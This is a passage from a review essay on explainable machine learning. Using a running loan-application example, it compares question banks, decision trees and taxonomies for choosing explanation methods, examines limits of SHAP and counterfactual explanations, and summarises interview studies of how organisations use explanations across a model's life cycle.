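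Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, compared the question bank with what people said while using a system. Twelve art historians thought aloud for about 25 minutes each while searching museum collections with an image-retrieval program. Three researchers then tried to match the remarks to the bank's 49 questions and had to add 11, including what a button does, which museum an image came from and who is responsible for the system. They also struggled to tell some existing questions apart. For example, "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark.

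Sipos and colleagues also object that Liao and colleagues left usability needs out of the original bank because the available guidelines did not explain how to act on them. They argue that a need should count whether or not anyone can meet it. The same objection applies to a bank built from existing methods. One program and 12 specialists are too few to establish how common the missing questions are, but enough to show that the list was incomplete.

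Researchers still build on the bank. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) addresses six of the bank's needs with five explanation methods, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) has a larger bank that also lists a user group for each question.

### Who translates the question into a tool

Somebody has to sort the applicant's question into a category before the bank is any use. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, express the difficulty formally. They write a person's uncertainty as ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the model's output and φ is the gap in his understanding, including why he wants to close it. E is the set of available tools, and E\*(ω) is the subset that would resolve this uncertainty. If he picks the tool ê, the selection problem occurs when

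ê ∉ E\*(ω).

The applicant can avoid this only if he knows, before seeing any explanation, what kind of question he is asking and which tools he could use to answer it. A developer who chooses for him knows the tools but may misjudge what he wants to find out.

Two applicants with the same record and score might both ask "Why did you refuse me?", one because he wants to apply again and the other because he suspects discrimination. A question bank would put them in the same category because their words are the same, but φ includes the reason for asking, so E\*(ω) may contain different tools for each. Vlases and Morrison suggest that a language model sort questions into categories like those in the bank, perhaps after asking about the person's goal. Their evidence that people choose badly is indirect, such as the trouble Sipos and colleagues had with the bank. They leave direct tests of that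 premise, and any comparison between their system and unaided choice, to future work.

Specialists have trouble choosing too. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey of 43 people in which 20.9% had not known which explanation method to choose and 46.5% gave popularity as a reason for choosing one. The sample is small, but the respondents mostly work with explanation tools, so an applicant can hardly be expected to choose better.

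### The AI Explainability 360 decision tree

Arya and colleagues designed their decision tree for AI Explainability 360, the IBM toolkit that contains ProtoDash, TED and CEM. A designer starts at the top and answers one question at a time:

1. Should the explanation be static or interactive? An interactive one lets people ask for more detail or a different explanation. The original toolkit had no method on this branch.
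2. For a static explanation, is the subject the data or the model? Someone who wants to understand the data then chooses between samples, distributions and features. ProtoDash picks representative samples, and DIP-VAE learns high-level features from images.
3. If the subject is the model, should the explanation be local or global?
4. For a local explanation, should the model supply its own reasons, or should a post-hoc method supply them? TED is on the self-explaining branch. On the post-hoc branch, the designer chooses between samples, which lead to ProtoDash, and features, which lead to CEM.
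5. For a global explanation, should the model be directly readable? If so, the designer can train a small set of rules with BRCG or a weighted combination of rules with GLRM. If the model already exists, she chooses between visualising it and building a surrogate, for which the toolkit has ProfWeight.

All the questions in the tree are about the explanation rather than the person receiving it. The loan officer and the applicant get different tools only because Arya and colleagues answer the questions differently for each of them. The tree doesn't help a designer work out whether an officer would rather see similar applicants or a list of inputs.

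The tree's branches are also broad. Arya and colleagues place LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations with CEM, on the branch for static, local, post-hoc explanations of a model by its features. Slides from IBM (2019) show LIME and SHAP in the tree itself. The tree therefore separates an explanation of one refusal from an explanation of the whole model, but it does not separate the reasons for a refusal from the changes that would reverse it.

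### The officer and the applicant in both schemes

In Arya and colleagues' scenario, the loan officer wants to know whether the model was right to recommend approving an applicant called Alice. The officer wants a single explanation of one result from a finished model, so the path is static, model, local and post-hoc. Arya and colleagues then choose samples, which leads to ProtoDash, because the officer could gain confidence from seeing similar people whom the bank also approved. If past officers recorded their reasons, the officer could instead take the self-explaining branch to TED.

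To use the question bank, the designer must first decide what kind of question the officer is asking. The most obvious reading is "Why did the model approve Alice?", for which the 2021 guide offers ProtoDash, but also LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and gives no basis for choosing among them. The officer might instead be asking how far she can rely on the score. That is a question about performance, for which the guide refers the designer to the uncertainty of the prediction. The tree has no branch for that, even though deciding whether to follow a recommendation is a central part of the officer's job.

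The rejected applicant, whom Arya and colleagues call Bob, wants to know why the bank refused him and what he could change. The path in the tree is again static, model, local and post-hoc, but it now ends with features because he wants an explanation based on his own profile. This path leads to CEM. In the question bank, these are two separate questions, and only the one about what he could change leads to CEM.

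| Question | Tools from the tree | Examples from the question bank's 2021 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Officer: Why did the model approve Alice? | ProtoDash, or TED if past officers recorded reasons | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Officer: How sure is the model about Alice? | No branch | Uncertainty of the prediction |
| Applicant: Why did the bank refuse me? | CEM, with LIME and SHAP on the same branch | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
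| Applicant: What could I change? | CEM, with other counterfactual methods on the same branch | CEM, DiCE and other counterfactual methods |

The schemes agree best on what Bob could change, but this is weak confirmation because they aren't independent. Q. Vera Liao worked on both the toolkit and the question bank, and the guide takes many of its examples from the toolkit. For the "why" questions, the bank gives the officer and Bob the same list, but the tree gives them different tools. The tools differ because of Arya and colleagues' untested judgement that an officer would prefer past cases and an applicant his own features.

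Bob might also ask whether the bank discriminates against people like him. The nearest category in the question bank is data, since the guide includes potential biases in the documentation of training data. A datasheet might show that the bank had few immigrant borrowers, but not how the model treats them. The tree's data branch would offer typical past applicants or learned features, which are no better as evidence for a complaint.

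Neither scheme includes the type of model among its choices. Liao and colleagues deliberately ignored which models each method can explain, to concentrate on what users see. But CEM, in the IBM toolkit, belongs to a class of methods that generally need access to the model's internals, which a bank that bought its model from a vendor may not have. For this reason, Liao and colleagues present the guide as a suggestion and advise designers to make the final choice with the engineers who know the model.

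### One method in several classes

Many designers will turn to a general taxonomy of explanation methods instead of either scheme. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of sorting methods. Some taxonomies sort by functioning, which is how a method extracts information from the model, for instance by altering inputs slightly. Some sort by result, such as feature importance, a surrogate model or examples. Conceptual taxonomies describe each method on several separate dimensions, such as whether it is local or global and whether it works on any model. Mixed taxonomies combine these approaches, often listing "local" and "visual" as separate categories even though a method can be both.

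The same method can therefore be put in different classes. Three of the reviewed papers classify LIME as a surrogate or as "explanation by simplification", which means much the same, while another puts it under feature importance. Counterfactual explanations are classified as local in one paper, as example-based in another, and under features in Arya and colleagues' tree.

These labels matter when someone bases advice about users on them. Speith suggests that people without much background in machine learning can often understand feature importance and examples quickly, whereas surrogate models suit people who know how to probe them. A designer who followed this advice would give the applicant LIME if her taxonomy listed it under feature importance and withhold it if the taxonomy listed it as a surrogate, even though LIME would show the applicant the same list of inputs and weights under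 either label. So before using a taxonomy to select a tool, the designer needs to know what its classes describe and should check what the tool shows its user. Combining one author's classes with another's advice about audiences is especially risky.

Speith defends the taxonomies by arguing that they may reasonably differ when their purposes differ. He compares this to explanatory pluralism in the philosophy of science, where different explanations of one thing can be legitimate. In his view, sorting methods by how they function helps people who develop new ones, while sorting them by result helps people who choose one for an application. The defence works for LIME, which alters the input, fits a surrogate and reports feature weights, so all of these classifications are true.

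DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, two feature-attribution methods for neural networks, have been classified in conflicting ways. McDermid and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as based on altering inputs, and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Samek and Müller place Integrated Gradients among the methods that alter inputs, and DeepLIFT among those that exploit the model's structure. Both pairs of labels are supposed to describe how the methods function, so a difference in purpose cannot explain the disagreement. Speith also thinks that differences of purpose should affect a taxonomy's details more than its main categories.

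Even with a consistent taxonomy, a designer would still have to work out what users need. Speith recommends sorting by result to people choosing a tool because they usually have a good idea of what kind of explanation their users need, but the bank's designer is still trying to find that out. Schwalbe and Finzel merged more than 50 surveys into one taxonomy, but they explicitly leave the analysis of use cases and requirements to others.

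Speith proposes recording functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions and letting a method have several values on one dimension, so that LIME can be both a surrogate and a form of feature importance. He also proposes a searchable database of classified methods and several decision trees for different fields. The same question could appear on different branches of a tree, unlike in Arya and colleagues' tree, so that a designer could reach one method for more than one purpose.

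## Whether a tool answers the question it is assigned

Liao and colleagues' guide and Arya and colleagues' tree both match SHAP to questions that an applicant might ask. Such a match is useful only if the applicant can get the answer from the tool's output. Researchers can test this for feature attribution without a user study. If two models produce the same attributions but the correct answer to the user's question differs between them, the attributions cannot contain that answer.

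### Two loan models with the same attributions

SHAP starts from a value function. For a set S of inputs, v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and the others take random values from the comparison records. The SHAP value of input i, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives in this standard form, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

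Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the average score when input i switches from random values to the applicant's own. If the inputs switch one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly those in S switch before i. The SHAP value is therefore the average of this change over all possible orders.

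Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs, *a* (has a steady job) and *b* (has a guarantor), each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Model 1 gives 3 points if both are 1 and 0 points otherwise. Model 2 gives 1 point if at least one is 1 and 0 points otherwise. The lender approves applicants who score at least 1 point. An applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor scores 0 under both models, and the average score is 0.75 under both.

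| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Average score, model 1 | Average score, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a only | 0 | 0.5 |
| b only | 0 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, each with a weight of ½:

Model 1: φₐ = ½ (0 − 0.75) + ½ (0 − 0) = −0.375

Model 2: φₐ = ½ (0.5 − 0.75) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.375

The calculation for b is identical. Under model 2 the applicant would get the loan by finding either a job or a guarantor, but under model 1 he would need both. The attributions are the same in both cases, so he can't learn from them which model he faces. A counterfactual search would distinguish the two.

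A better algorithm for computing attributions would not help. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together, and two of them determine the attributions here. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, which is −0.75, and interchangeable inputs must get equal shares, so each input gets −0.375. This is a reasonable answer to "Why is my score below average?", but it does not answer "What should I change?"

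### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result for continuous inputs, such as income, and attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the model's output minus the average output over the comparison records. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference record to the applicant's.

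The user in the theorem wants to know how the output behaves when one input moves a limited distance from its current value, for instance whether more income would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, in which the user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. Someone who ignores the model and rejects the first hypothesis with probability τ gets a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its output,

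specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and some comparison records must lie outside the range of interest (one training record can be enough). Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

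The proof uses the fact that a complete and linear attribution depends on the model's output for comparison records far from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues can alter the model there to give income any attribution they choose, without changing how the model behaves near him. They can therefore construct one model in which more income helps him and another in which it hurts him, with the same attribution for income in both. The same construction works when the user wants to know whether a model reacts at all to a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

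A worst-case theorem doesn't show how attributions perform on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them with neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They moved one input up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded which direction gave the higher output, and checked whether the attribution predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, including those on spurious features. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient at the record being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

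SHAP's poor result is probably due partly to the rule used to read its attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues took a high attribution to mean that raising the input would raise the output. But in a linear model, a SHAP value is the input's weight multiplied by how far the input is above or below its average. If earning more would help an applicant with a below-average income, his income still gets a negative value, just as a and b did in the lender's two models. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications read attributions this way, so the experiment is a fair test of common practice. A more careful reader might do better on simple models, though the theorem rules out a guarantee for rich ones.

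There are ways around the result. Attributions do identify the behaviour of linear models, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and querying the model directly. To find out whether the score reacts to an input, the user runs the model on n random values near the current one and looks for a change. Suppose the output cannot change more than L times as fast as the input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. This test never gives a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

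1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, an output change of 1% and an input change of 5%, five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90%. Ten inputs that vary together require about 20,000 runs. A developer can usually run that many, but an applicant normally has no access to the bank's model and would need the bank to run the queries.

The bank's gradient-boosting model changes its output in steps, so it does not strictly meet the theorem's second assumption. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion that covers decision trees. Someone who already knows a prediction can use its explanation to rule out every model that would have produced a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if this leaves a less complex set of models, as measured by Rademacher complexity from learning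 theory. By this definition, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. A gradient-boosting model is a sum of shallow trees, but a single tree that computed the same sum would usually be very deep, so the exception for shallow trees is unlikely to help the bank.

Counterfactual explanations also fail this test for differentiable functions, unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change. They can still be useful to the applicant, since the model would approve the altered record. But an auditor learns very little from one about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the record.

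### The disagreement problem

Developers often run several attribution methods on the same prediction and get different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often encountered disagreements. Almost all thought it meaningless to compare the raw scores, because SHAP and LIME measure different things. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs.

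Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table compares the top three inputs in hypothetical SHAP and LIME explanations for the refused applicant. SHAP ranks debts first (negative), missed payments second (negative) and income third (positive). LIME ranks debts first, income second and missed payments third, all negative.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
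| Feature agreement | Share of the top inputs that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.5 |

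They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, which has seven inputs for each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but any two lists of five inputs out of seven must share at least three, so it could not fall below 0.6. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants. On news texts, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. The results for images depended on the unit of analysis. LIME and KernelSHAP, the usual program for approximating SHAP values, had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image regions, but two gradient-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

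In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of cases and Gradient×Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure of fidelity.

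Fourteen people are too few for precise percentages, but both popular reasons are poor. A developer who rejects explanations that surprise her will miss cases where the model does behave surprisingly. SHAP's theory is no guarantee either, because its completeness is one of the two properties the impossibility theorem relies on.

Later work found that explanations can disagree even when the developer uses only SHAP. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions can differ between classes of model even when the models make the same predictions. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs can also change which inputs rank highest, and measures based on the size of the attributions can hide this. A refused applicant might therefore get a different main reason if the bank ran SHAP again.

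Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the methods calculate different quantities. LIME describes the model in a neighbourhood of the record, while SHAP compares the record with a wider population. Of the two common versions of SHAP, one fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, and the other uses values that tend to occur with them. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, which income and debts rarely are. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

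Other papers try to reduce the disagreement or make use of it. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the data into regions where interactions and correlations between inputs have little influence, so that the methods give more consistent results within each one. *XALIGN* (2026) uses disagreement to learn about the model, which can work for a developer who knows what each method calculates. But methods can agree without answering the user's question. In the two-input loan example, every complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike gives −0.375, and the applicant still doesn't know whether to make one change or two.

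### Defining a correct explanation for each task

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare an explanation to a statistic such as a mean, which summarises something complicated and answers only certain questions. In their view, attribution methods give such different results that they cannot all measure the same idea of importance, but a counterfactual explanation answers one clear question. When a measure for the user's question already exists, they recommend using it directly. The bank's auditor should therefore calculate a fairness measure, such as the difference in approval rates between groups, instead of checking whether ethnicity has a small attribution.

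In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should define what makes an explanation correct for each purpose. Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions but are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a loan applicant's bank balance, X₁, equals his capacity to repay, Y, minus his holiday spending, X₂, and that holiday spending is unrelated to capacity. The best linear model adds the spending back, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. SHAP, LIME and several other methods then attribute part of the prediction to holiday spending, although it provides no information about repayment on its own. Automatic faithfulness measures don't expose the problem, because removing X₂ makes the predictions worse. Using a readable model doesn't expose it either, because people can misread the linear model's weight on X₂ in the same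 way.

The attribution is correct in the sense that the model does use holiday spending, and Haufe and colleagues accept that this is what a developer needs to know when she wants to remove unused inputs. A regulator who finds a weight on sex needs to know whether the model is using a link between sex and the outcome or removing the influence of sex from another input. A doctor may want to know whether the model relies on something with no biological relevance. Haufe and colleagues say that no current method meets all three needs. They propose starting with users' needs, translating these into formal requirements, and only then designing methods and testing them on data with known correct answers. Most matching schemes also start with needs, but then match them directly to existing tools.

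Some critics of SHAP want to repair it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reports that SHAP can give the most importance to irrelevant inputs and none to critical ones, but traces this to the usual value function rather than to Shapley values, and proposes a different function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to a model with continuous inputs and outputs. A new value function may well correct such errors, but it would not show the applicant whether he needs a job, a guarantor or both, because two interchangeable inputs would still each get half of the total.

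The best-supported defence of SHAP concerns a much narrower task, deciding which inputs to drop from a model. Developers often drop those with the smallest average SHAP values, ignoring sign. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model for which this goes wrong. The model's output clearly depends on an input whose SHAP value is zero for every record in the data. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs for those combinations can cancel out the input's real effect.

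Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that the average also covers those unusual combinations. They prove that a low average then justifies dropping the input, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly. This guarantee applies to the developer's decision about the whole model, but not to any conclusion the applicant might draw about his own refusal. Bordt and colleagues also expect attributions to be useful mainly to experts, but they warn against assuming that attributions reliably reveal spurious correlations. Researchers have tested that use in experiments on model defects.

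### What a counterfactual leaves out about the world

A counterfactual explanation describes the model's behavior, so it can be true even if the applicant could not make the change it describes without changing something else. In the holiday example, the program could raise X₂, leave X₁ alone and report that the applicant would have been approved with more holiday spending. This is true of the model but useless as advice, because spending more on holidays would lower his balance by the same amount and leave his score unchanged.

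Even a change that raises the score may not affect the outcome the score predicts. Haufe and colleagues compare this to treating a symptom, which may change a diagnostic model's output without curing the disease. Similarly, an applicant might raise his score by closing an unused credit card and be no more able to repay the loan. The explanation would have given him what he wanted while making the bank's score less accurate. To work out an action's real effects, the designer needs a causal model of how income, debts and repayment influence each other. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that exact advice generally requires complete knowledge of this causal model, which nobody can recover from past loan records alone.

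Lay people can easily miss the difference. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI, a second learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000, and a third also saw counterfactual explanations. These covered nine factors, some deliberately implausible. According to one, for example, the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

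People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors to raise his salary, but seeing the prediction alone had no such effect. The explanations didn't significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, so they seem to have shifted beliefs about causes specifically. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the effect. Tešić and Hahn invented the explanations, and every one implied that the factor would help, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real bank. Still, the result counts against Bordt and colleagues' view that people can interpret counterfactual explanations without specialised knowledge. An applicant may understand what the model would have done and still draw the wrong conclusion about what would make him better able to repay.

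## Assigning explanations to life-cycle stages

Some designers match an explanation to a stage of the model's life as well as to a person and a question. Three research teams have interviewed people who work on models to learn who needs explanations at each stage. Two later papers propose complete systems. One assigns explanation methods to the steps of building a model, and the other keeps a single record of the model that can supply everyone's explanations.

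### Deployed explanations mostly served engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people in two groups. The first was about 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, interviewed them about what made models hard to deploy and whether explanations would help. The second was about 30 people at about 20 organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, civil-society groups and universities. These people described which explanations their organisations had deployed and who received them.

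The data scientists hoped explanations would help at several stages. While building a model, they wanted to know why it did badly on certain records and which inputs they could drop. Those in finance also had to get each model through an internal audit, where they wanted to check whether small changes to an input caused suspiciously large changes in the output. After deployment, some companies needed explanations they could give customers for underwriting decisions or in response to complaints. One organisation could already measure how far each input had drifted from the training data, but wanted to know which drifting inputs had much effect on the model.

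The second group described explanations already in use, and Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples.

| What the model does | Explanation | Audience | How the organisation judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Assesses insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Finds malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
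| Plans cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
| Detects smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Analyses sentiment | Feature attribution | Engineers | A mathematical norm |
| Predicts access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers | A mathematical norm |
| Detects objects | Adversarial perturbation (a small change that makes the model err) | Engineers | A mathematical norm |

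Engineers were the audience in five of the eight cases and domain experts in three. None of the explanations went to the people affected by the decisions. The list is a selection, so the proportions are only illustrative, but engineers were also the most common audience across all the interviews, followed by domain experts. Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision with it. A loan officer fits that definition, but they count loan officers as domain experts. Their conclusion that explanations rarely reach end users is therefore about people such as loan applicants.

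Some of these uses conflict with the usual matches. Arya and colleagues recommend a counterfactual method for the rejected applicant, but the only counterfactual explanations on the list went to engineers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues link global explanations to developers, but nobody in the second group reported deploying one. The engineers used local explanations to check individual predictions, for example by asking whether the most important inputs made sense.

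The organisations judged all eight explanations with formal measures. Three used completeness, meaning that the attributions add up correctly. Attributions that add up may still not help a loan officer decide, so the first row shows that a lender gave its officers feature attributions, but not whether the officers benefited.

The interviews also showed why organisations kept explanations from the public. Organisations treated a domain expert's judgement as the correct answer, and explanations often conflicted with it, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Engineers could usefully investigate such a conflict, but it was awkward in front of a customer. Some organisations therefore had an expert check each explanation before a user saw it. Organisations also withheld explanations because some took too long to compute during a live decision, plausible counterfactuals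 were hard to find, and detailed explanations could help outsiders reconstruct private data.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which came out of a one-day workshop with the Partnership on AI, repeats the finding that developers use current methods mainly for debugging. It cites the interviews as its evidence, so it does not independently confirm the finding. The paper also recommends that researchers find out how and when people outside the organisation want explanations.

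### Who asked for what on text projects

For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of one large technology and consulting company in August and September 2019. All had worked on a project that analysed text, such as contracts or medical papers, and had explained to someone else how such a system works. Most were researchers or data scientists, and the rest were product managers, strategists and designers. Because the projects were confidential, the team could not interview clients or end-users, so everything about what clients wanted comes from the company's staff.

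While the company was building a model, mainly its developers asked for explanations. They wanted to know which features of language the model had learned, how its results changed with a different dataset, and how its settings affected it. Researchers also looked for unwanted behaviour, such as a model that linked "he" with doctors and "she" with nurses. One researcher had built a visual tool that showed which part of a neural network caused such behaviour, so that a developer could remove or adjust that part.

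The next stage was a proof of concept, in which the company showed a client a basic model and discussed how to adapt it. The questions now came from clients and their domain experts. Medical specialists wanted to know which public data a model had been trained on, so they could judge whether it would work on their own records. Clients also asked whether a model was safe to use and complied with data-protection law. One team first explained its model to domain experts with diagrams and equations, but switched after a few weeks to examples and a rough description of how the model worked.

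Feature attributions and counterfactual searches would provide hardly any of these answers. The company needed to describe its data, state what the model could not yet do, and discuss how much work the client was willing to put in. Most of this falls under the data and output categories in Liao and colleagues' question bank, and the guide recommends documentation for both.

After deployment, clients asked for explanations when a result surprised them. One service listed the leading researchers in a medical field, and clients complained when names they expected were missing. The company then had to find out what had gone wrong, for instance whether the system had mistaken two people for one. One strategist used explanations to separate the model's mistakes from cases where the client disagreed with a decision.

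Clients also wanted to know what they could do about a result. A data scientist said clients often asked her whether they could change the feature an explanation identified, and if not, how knowing about it helped. Her example was the number of dependants on a loan application. A product manager described a similar problem with inputs that combine several variables, which mean nothing to a business user even when they affect the model's output.

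The same product manager told the interviewers about a chart that showed LIME results as percentages. Business users found it confusing, partly because the percentages did not add up to the model's confidence rating, and asked for a text summary instead. LIME's weights come from a separate, simpler model, so they need not add up to that rating. A text summary would hide the mismatch without changing the weights. The account is second-hand and describes a preference, so it doesn't show that text helped the users understand the model better or make better decisions.

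The life-cycle stage alone was often not enough to predict the audience or what it wanted. At one financial client, a specialist in machine-learning operations maintained the model at first, but in later projects IT staff with little experience of AI did this work, so the same kind of maintenance required a different explanation. Employees also disagreed about what to tell clients. One researcher said that some discussions could be only about accuracy figures, while a product manager preferred to leave numbers out because they could make people uncomfortable.

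Several of the company's employees limited their explanations to avoid revealing how a proprietary model worked. A researcher who had analysed a workplace forum warned that an explanation could identify individual employees or their departments. Dhanorkar and colleagues present the life cycle as a way to think through who might need an explanation, but don't offer a table that assigns tools to stages.

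### Industrial models and the cluster at evaluation

Decker and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, interviewed 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes for 45 to 60 minutes each. They prepared eleven hypotheses to guide the interviews, nearly all of which claimed a benefit of explanations, such as improved testing. The paper reports the answers without quotations or counts, so readers can't tell how many people held each view.

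The paper is also inconsistent about whom the team interviewed. The text gives 19 data scientists and two safety engineers, but the table of participants lists 11 data scientists and three safety engineers. The table's total for everyone in industrial automation is 19, which may be where the mistaken number of data scientists came from. The table's row for managers contains 3, 3 and 2 but gives a total of 7. If there were 8 managers, the roles add up to 36, so 11 is probably the right number of data scientists. Either way, the sample had only one domain expert, although much of the paper is about how explanations help data scientists and domain experts work together.

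Decker and colleagues then compared the interviews with published research at each stage.

| Stage | What interviewees reported | What research offered |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and understanding | They expected explanations to expose bias and wrong labels, but rarely used the methods designed for this. | Many methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training records |
| Modelling | They lacked help with choosing a type of model and its settings. | Some methods that explain the effect of settings |
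| Evaluation | Supporters already used LIME and heatmaps of images extensively, while doubters relied on performance figures. | The largest body of methods |
| Deployment | They wanted explanations in the user's own terms and found many methods too slow. | Faster approximations, but no standard displays |
| Monitoring and maintenance | They had many requirements but no standard solution. | Few dedicated methods |

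Post-hoc methods are concentrated at the evaluation stage, partly because they need a trained model. Most methods for finding faulty data also need one. If the loan developer suspects that some labels are wrong, she has to train a model, find the past loans that most influenced it, correct any wrong labels among them and train it again. This method is used after modelling but solves a data-preparation problem. If a scheme listed each method under only one stage, a developer who looked under the other would miss this one.

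Explanations had limited use even during model evaluation. Data scientists agreed that explanations helped them check whether a model had learned meaningful relationships, but often did not find them helpful for deciding whether it was ready for deployment. That decision also depends on how the model handles records unlike its training data, which explanations alone cannot determine.

Interviewees disagreed most about monitoring. Some expected service technicians or operators to do it with suitable training and dashboards. Others thought only data scientists had the skills, or that it would take a whole team. Interviewees also disagreed about whether to watch the model, the data or a business figure such as a factory's throughput. The researchers collected 14 requirements for explanation tools at this stage, including the type and urgency of an error, its cause, a recommended action and advice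 on adjusting the model. A feature attribution would meet only a few of these. Some research methods treat a shift in a model's explanations as an early sign that its performance may be declining. Others look for the cause of a decline, but several of these need a causal graph of how the data arise.

Decker and colleagues report little evidence for their hypothesis that explanations support audits, because interviewees did not yet know what regulation would require. Some thought that certifiers could test a model on hidden data without having to understand it. Others expected certifiers to use explanation methods themselves or to demand them from developers.

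The interviewees in all three studies were mostly technical staff and managers, so the studies are better evidence of what organisations supplied than of what loan officers or applicants need. The latest study dates from 2023, and practice may have changed since.

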